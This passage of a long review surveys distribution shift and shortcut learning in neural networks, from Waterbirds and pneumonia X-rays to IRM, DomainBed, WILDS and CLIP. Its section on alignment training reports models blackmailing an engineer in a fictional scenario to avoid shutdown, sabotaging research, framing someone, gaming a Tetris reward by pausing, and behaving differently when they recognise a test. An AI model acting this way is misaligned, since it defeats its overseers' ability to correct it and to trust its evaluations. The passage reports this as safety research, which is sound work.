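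Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on three collections of digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell. Accuracy on the source kept improving, so a developer who monitored only the source would have continued training.

*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that estimates energies from detector signals. When only the mix of energies differed between the two domains, domain-adversarial training made the predictions worse. At stronger settings, the error on the source grew tenfold and the predictions no longer bore any relation to the true energies. The paper proposes first training a second network to compress and reconstruct source signals, then checking whether it reconstructs target signals equally well. If it does, the detector is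 probably behaving as before and it is better not to adapt the model. This check can detect unfamiliar kinds of signal, but it would miss a concept shift in which familiar signals came to correspond to different energies.

### Learners that may refuse

A bound is of little use to a developer who can't compute it, and even the divergence can take impractically long to estimate. In a newer approach, testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and either returns a model with a guarantee about its test error or rejects the task. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. Roughly, these algorithms check whether certain features vary together in the test inputs as they do in the training inputs.

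The guarantee assumes nothing about the distribution of test inputs. But the learner is only required to accept when the inputs have not shifted at all, so it may reject a harmless shift. The algorithm is fast for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type and well-behaved training data. For more general networks, the time it may need grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer, which rules it out for anything like a current language model.

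The guarantee was also rather loose, because it allowed an error of $\lambda$ plus the lowest training error of any classifier in the class. If there is no shift and the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, $\lambda$ is 10% (5% on each domain), so the guarantee allows an error of 15%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removed the training-error term. Its method looks for a model $h$ that disagrees with each classifier $f$ in the class on test inputs no more often than $f$ is wrong on training data, give or take a small margin. This holds for the best joint classifier $h^*$ too, so the test error of $h$ is at most about the training error of $h^*$ plus its test error. That sum is $\lambda$, so the guaranteed error in the example falls to about 10%.

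Stavropoulos notes that the remaining term, $\lambda$, is unavoidable in the worst case and generally impossible to estimate without test labels. With the new guarantee, a developer knows that a model will do nearly as well as $\lambda$ allows, but not whether $\lambda$ is 1% or 60%. The guarantee also requires a sample of test inputs, which a developer won't have if the model is going to a hospital that hasn't opened yet. Methods that use no target data have to rely on differences among several training domains, and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) works out how many domains that takes.

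## 2014 to 2026: networks that learn the wrong feature

The theory of distribution shift bounds how far a model's error can rise in a new setting, but it doesn't identify what the model has learned. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated abstract patterns that a trained image network labelled as familiar objects, such as a guitar, with almost complete confidence, even though the network did well on ordinary photographs. It had presumably learned to detect something that guitars have in photographs, perhaps curves or parallel strings, and responded to that feature wherever it occurred.

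Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many puzzling failures have this form. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test cases from the training distribution but fails on cases from elsewhere. On their account, the network in the guitar example does generalise, but in a way nobody intended.

### Stars, moons and three rules that fit

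Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the stars and moons could appear in any corner, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position instead of their shape.

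At least three rules fit the training pictures: one uses shape, one uses location, and one uses the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on held-out pictures from the same source can't show which rule it has learned, because all three give the same answers. A network that has learned a shortcut does well on those pictures, whereas one that has overfitted in the ordinary way has memorised its examples and does badly on them. The shortcut problem also differs from Marcus's even-number task, where the network had no evidence about the last digit because it never varied in training, whereas the location of a star did vary and predicted the answer perfectly.

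Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

A convolutional network would not have learned the location rule, because it treats every position alike. The same design solved the even-number task, but it only prevents shortcuts that depend on location, and convolutional networks readily learn others. Explicit variables would not remove the problem either. The rule "whatever stands on grass is a cow" has a variable and applies to every *x* in the same way, but it is still wrong. A neurosymbolic system can also inherit a shortcut from the network that supplies its symbols.

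### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured how much relying on a shortcut can reduce a network's accuracy. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land.

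| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these pictures correctly, or 95%. It misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the same rule would score 50%.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, weighted to match the mix in training, its average accuracy was 97.3%. In the worst of the four groups, waterbirds on land, it was 60.0%, when guessing would give 50%. This group has little effect on the average because it makes up only 1.2% of the training mix, so getting every picture in it wrong would lower the average by at most 1.2 points.

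A network that used only the background would have scored zero in that group. This network also used the bird, but not enough to classify images reliably when the background was misleading.

The same pattern appeared in two larger datasets. A network that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate in its worst group. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. A language model that detected whether one sentence contradicts another was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate in its worst group. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used words such as *never* and *nobody*, so these words predicted a contradiction, even though a sentence can contain them without contradicting the other.

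Training methods that target the worst group's error can raise the Waterbirds figure to about 85%. However, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that most methods it tested lose accuracy when the mix of species within the smallest group changes.

### How an X-ray reveals the hospital

Sagawa and colleagues planted their shortcut, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in ordinary medical data, which they described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia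 above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. This is partly because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. About nine tenths of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four fifths of the other cases came from the NIH. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would score 0.861.

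Zech and colleagues trained another network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so hiding the token would not have solved the problem.

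The pneumonia network's score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients overstated how well it recognised pneumonia. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. These scores are a better measure, because knowing which hospital system a patient belongs to doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one. The network's score in Indiana was above both, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that it became worse at recognising pneumonia there.

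To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each system. Overall, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the sets divided these cases differently between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
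| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on patients from the hospital systems they were trained on. Their scores in Indiana fell, but the size of that drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The improvement on the training systems is solid evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut whenever it was available.

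*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar failure in networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The networks were accurate on images from sources in the training data but performed poorly on images from other sources.

Testing at another hospital will not expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A network could learn to detect the tube and might pass tests at every hospital in the country, but it would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no tube yet.

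### A cat with an elephant's skin

Even a network that uses the object to classify a picture may rely on the wrong feature of it. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and other colleagues altered pictures so that shape and texture disagreed, for instance by giving a cat an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. Standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture, and ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time.

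A network can identify the object in many ImageNet photographs by texture alone, so it can score well without learning much about shape. Geirhos and his co-workers repainted the training photographs in random artistic styles, which made texture uninformative. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures relied mainly on shape. The network was therefore capable of learning to use shape, but training on the original photographs did little to encourage it.

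Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcuts, because a larger collection of cow photographs still shows mostly cows on grass. That is still a good reason for caution, but the bias towards texture did shrink. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights and a far larger training set, chose the shape 87% of the time when shape and texture conflicted.

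### Why training finds the shortcut

One explanation for shortcut learning is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest rule that works. To test it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues paired pictures of handwritten digits with pictures of vehicles. A 0 always accompanied a car and a 1 always accompanied a truck, so either picture was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, even though networks trained on the vehicles alone can tell cars from trucks.

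This is stronger evidence than Waterbirds, where shape was a better guide than background but the two rarely conflicted. Here the vehicle was exactly as reliable as the digit, and the networks still did not use it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) likewise describes a tendency to learn easy features instead of those that make up the object. Geirhos and colleagues cite extreme cases in which the answer depends on a single pixel.

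Gradient descent may explain more concretely what makes a feature easy to learn. Suppose a unit receives two signals about a picture of a bird. The background signal is +2 for water and −2 for land. The signal for the bird's shape is weaker, +0.5 for a waterbird and −0.5 for a landbird. The unit multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and outputs "waterbird" if the total is positive.

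In training, the two signals always agree. Both weights start at zero, and each changes in proportion to the unit's error and to its own signal, much as in the update rule that Marcus analysed. The error is the same for both, so the background weight grows four times as fast. By the time the shape weight reaches 1, the background weight is 4. For a waterbird on land, the total is then

$$(-2 \times 4) + (0.5 \times 1) = -7.5$$

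and the unit answers "landbird". Shape alone would have fitted every training picture just as well. The imbalance also persists, because the error shrinks as the unit gets more confident, and both weights then almost stop changing. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common measure of error in classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

Waterbirds differs from this example because its 240 mismatched pictures still cause errors once the network has learned the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what using the background alone would give. Longer training raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%. The network apparently learned the background first and more about the birds later. By the end of training, it correctly classified all 56 training pictures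 of waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised some of them.

The preference for simple rules is also a leading explanation of why networks generalise at all, so a developer can't simply remove it. It also doesn't explain every failure, because copies of the same network can fail differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. The 50 copies had almost identical accuracy on the usual test, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures with changes such as pixelation or altered contrast. Copies of a network that detects eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

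D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Simplicity bias explains why models trained the same way share a failure, as when they all rely on the digit instead of the vehicle, while underspecification explains why they differ where neither the data nor the bias determines their behaviour. A hospital that has tested one model on its own patients therefore can't assume that a retrained version will behave the same, even if the developer uses the same data and code.

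### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can affect what a system does as well as how it classifies pictures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, named distributional shift as one of five practical safety problems. One of its examples is a cleaning robot whose methods are safe in an office but dangerous on a factory floor.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a network that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, to play the video game CoinRun. The agent has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

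In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to a new setting, but it uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. In the game CoinRun, the designers rewarded agents for reaching a coin, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so reaching the end earned the same reward. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of those levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer. Geirhos and colleagues mention a different failure, in which an algorithm learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

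Whether the CoinRun agent has a goal at all is debatable. Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule, adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its behaviour. "Move right and avoid obstacles" explains most of what the agent did. But the risk is the same either way, because a system that stays competent while doing the wrong thing can cause more harm than one that stops working.

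### Which alignment training carries over

Alignment training, which teaches language models to behave well, can also fail outside its training distribution. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to gaps in its alignment training. Nearly all of the training examples were ordinary chats, whereas in the scenario the model acted on its own and used software tools.

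They found that, in a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the name, which resembles a shortcut.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

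| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The first result is surprising because thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made little difference. The last result is more important for generalisation. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test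 improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

As with Waterbirds, the model does well on familiar cases and worse elsewhere. The same problem affected a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used the broader methods.

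Other material that looked nothing like the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Varying the training environments helped too, even when some of the variation was descriptions of tools the model never needed.

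Kutasov and colleagues think that the advice works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it. When they left out the final step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered, but it is less clear what made some better than others, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't fully explain the mechanism. The advice also differs from the test more in format than in content, since both involve reaching a goal by breaking rules or evading oversight.

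In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something close to underspecification in values. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The examples of good behaviour in the alignment training fitted more than one set of values.

Despite these successes, good generalisation is still not the norm. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, and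 gives several reasons for that work, including recent incidents in which AI systems, Claude among them, attacked real computer systems.

Measuring alignment also involves a distribution shift, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

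## 2019 to 2026: training for conditions never seen, and the benchmarks that tested it

Waterbirds and CoinRun changed an easily identified feature, such as a background or the position of a coin. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set without any deliberate change, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in roughly the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. On the 10,000 new photographs, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

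The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set than older ones did. This was evidence against the suspicion that researchers, after almost ten years of tuning models on the old test set, had fitted them to its particular pictures. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. A simple formula, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, fits the results well, so a model at 70% falls to 57.5% and a model at 80% falls to 68.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder, and when they kept only the easiest ones from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test set. A difference too subtle for them to avoid had lowered accuracy by about as much as the field gains in five years.

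By then, other researchers shared Marcus's concern about new conditions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was arguing by late 2019 that networks needed to generalise out of distribution. He thought they were still not very good at recombining familiar concepts in unprecedented situations, as a person does when breaking a car window with a headrest to escape. Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal that December. They differed over terminology and the history of the field, but AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods. A 2021 workshop, *Generalization beyond the training distribution in brains and machines*, described it as a consensus that networks were less robust than brains.

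Researchers agreed on the problem but had not settled how to solve it. Many machine learning researchers kept the existing network architectures and changed the training objective.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Developers normally shuffle their data before training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues pointed out that this throws away useful information. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass is a good predictor of cows in the shuffled data, but keeping the countries separate shows that its reliability varies between them, which suggests that grass has little to do with what makes something a cow.

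Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore keeps data from different sources apart, as "environments", and looks for features that relate to the answer in the same way in all of them. It treats a network as two parts: $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the aim is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ over all } \bar{w}, \text{ for every } e$$

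Ordinary training minimises the sum. The condition restricts the choice to features for which a single classifier is best in every environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then switched a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

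| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on colour, which was right more often than shape in both training environments. IRM produced one that mostly did not, because the right probability to assign to a colour differs between the environments. A red digit has the label 1 with a probability of 80% in one and 90% in the other, so a classifier that settles on 85% is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second. A classifier that uses shape can assign the right probability in both, because a digit of 5 or more has the label 1 with a probability of 75% in each.

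Solving the full problem would mean running one search inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and the program multiplies its output by a number $w$, fixed at 1. The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if $w$ changed. With the 85% colour rule, a smaller $w$ would lower the loss in the first environment and a larger one would lower it in the second, so the penalty is above zero in both. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

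IRM works only if the shortcut varies between environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, IRM would not have discarded it. Similarly, if doctors insert chest tubes equally often at every hospital in the training data, IRM would not discard the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung.

### When a network only looks invariant

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that the penalty can miss a shortcut even when the environments differ. For a simple mathematical model of data, the paper constructs a predictor that behaves exactly like the best invariant predictor on nearly all training examples, and like an ordinarily trained one on all other inputs. The penalty depends only on training examples, so it is tiny for this predictor. But if the test environment is far enough from the training ones, the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly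 every test input.

Marcus's even numbers raised the same difficulty, because two rules fitted them equally well. The theorem establishes that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the practical version, with the penalty, can miss the intended invariance and do worse than ordinary training on very simple problems modelled on the original examples.

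### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, has a narrower aim. Sagawa and colleagues developed it for cases like Waterbirds. The developer divides the training data into groups, and training lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $R_g$ for its average loss on group $g$.

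This method failed with large networks when used alone. They can fit every training picture, so their training loss is close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. The errors appear only on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the networks from fitting the training data so closely, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights more than usual. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 points on their three datasets, and average accuracy stayed high.

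Group DRO's success depends on how the developer draws the groups. In the coloured digits, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in each training environment, and shape only 75%. If the environments are the groups, group DRO will still learn to use colour. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain technical conditions, training for the worst environment is equivalent to giving the environments different weights, and no weighting makes colour less accurate than shape here. If the groups are instead the four combinations of colour and label, the colour rule gets two groups entirely wrong, so group DRO does not learn it. But to draw those groups, the developer must already suspect colour, whereas IRM requires only a record of which environment each example came from.

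### DomainBed

Researchers proposed many other methods for generalising to unseen domains, and usually reported that theirs beat ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to develop IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want a disappointing result.

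Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, each split into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one domain at a time, trained networks on the others and tested them on the one held out. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

Each method has settings, such as IRM's $\lambda$, that a developer needs data to choose. Using data from the hidden domain partly defeats the purpose of hiding it, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried this to see how much it mattered.

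| Method | All seven collections, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |

None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by as much as a point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attributed much of this to a larger network, careful tuning and extra training pictures made by cropping, flipping and recolouring the originals. Earlier papers had apparently compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

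On the coloured digits, IRM had a clear advantage only when its settings were chosen using data from the hidden domain. A developer who instead checks a network on data where colour predicts the label will pick settings that let it use colour. The coloured-digit scores average over all three environments, each hidden in turn, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the original experiment.

The comparison is less damaging to group DRO than it looks, because DomainBed measures average accuracy in a new domain, while Sagawa and colleagues designed their method to improve performance on the worst-performing of several known groups. Ordinary training did not do well in absolute terms either, scoring 47.2% on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wondered whether it was as good as any method could be or "simply as bad as every other alternative".

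### Hospitals, cameras and continents

Few people need a network to recognise cartoons after training it only on other kinds of picture, and those who do can usually collect some cartoons to train on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets, assembled with the help of specialists, in which the shift between training and test data arises in real use. One contains wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and others contain product reviews, computer code and tissue slides from five hospitals.

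In one WILDS task, a model has to identify land use from satellite images. The training images are from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. A standard model correctly classified 55.3% of the later images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, although it had trained on images from both regions. Methods designed for distribution shift did not close such gaps. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that reduce accuracy, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often shifts are harmful. They also list datasets where a shift did little harm.

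The tissue slides gave the most erratic results. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on slides from some of the hospitals. Accuracy on new slides from those hospitals barely predicted accuracy at an unseen hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on the former ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the latter.

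### Accuracy on the line

On most of the other shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicted its accuracy under the shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to transformers, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The points lay close to a straight line, below the line where the two would be equal. For several new versions of a standard collection of small photographs, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy under the shift. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

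The line is straight only on a stretched scale, because accuracy can't go above 100%. The probit function turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

$$\text{probit}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a \cdot \text{probit}(\text{old accuracy}) + b$$

If $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is zero, a model at 84.1% falls to 75.8% and a model at 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

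Miller and colleagues offered a simplified explanation in which two classes are round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift brings the clouds closer together, changes their spread and pushes them in a random direction. In such a space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction a given model uses to separate the classes. The push therefore barely affects any of the models, and the other two changes affect them all alike. If the clouds move to 70% of their former distance apart and their spread stays the same, the slope of the line is 0.7. The adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far accuracy can fall but gives no reason to expect a line.

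The line does not hold everywhere, so doing better in familiar conditions is not always the best way to prepare for new ones. The tissue slides are one exception. Photographs with a simple kind of random noise added are another, where the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse under the shift. A strong shortcut can also reverse it. On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 17 points higher than IRM in the training environments but 50 points lower in the test environment.

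Researchers can also use the line to judge attempts at robustness more fairly, since a model can do better under a shift simply because it is a better model overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposed subtracting the accuracy that the line predicts from the accuracy a model achieves under the shift, and called the difference effective robustness. Among 204 ImageNet models, few had positive effective robustness and also gained accuracy under the shift from the technique meant to make them robust, and none made large gains on both measures.

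### Why CLIP rose above the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". One version scored 63.4% on the usual ImageNet test and 42.3% on sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trained on ImageNet would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches, even if it scored 68% on the usual test. CLIP's advantage depended on how the new pictures differed from the usual ones. On a new version of the small-photograph collection, Miller and colleagues found that CLIP did only slightly better than its score on the original version would predict.

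*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness by varying one ingredient at a time. Training on a different collection of pictures made a large difference, while the number of pictures, the use of captions and the matching objective made little or none. The varied pictures might have taught CLIP more general features, or the pictures from the web might have included plenty of sketches, in which case sketches were never out of distribution for CLIP.

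Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found some evidence that CLIP generalises well because its training pictures resemble the test pictures. About 3% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A version of CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those with no similar training picture.

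They then removed the advantage and trained again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every web picture that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above 14%. They concluded that pictures resembling the test set explained only a small part of CLIP's robustness.

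A year later, some of the same researchers challenged that conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that deleting the closest matches had left millions of other drawings and paintings in the data. The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used it to assemble 57 million pictures, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on these and on two mixed sets of the same size.

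| Training pictures (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random web pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data barely affected accuracy on photographs but cut accuracy on renditions by almost half. The drop was even larger after the researchers removed stray photographs from the rendition tests.

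The two experiments can be reconciled because they removed different kinds of images from the training data. The 2023 experiment removed close matches for a sketch of a dog, but kept photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. CLIP may have combined a familiar object with a familiar style, a possibility raised in the 2023 paper. In Marcus's loose sense, such a picture lies inside the training space. The 2024 experiment removed the style itself, and CLIP lost most of its robustness. Diverse data therefore made CLIP robust largely because it included the kind of picture used in the test.

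A network trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learned from photographs also applies to drawings. The proportional loss on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this loss to persist with larger sets, but they had too few clean pictures to check.

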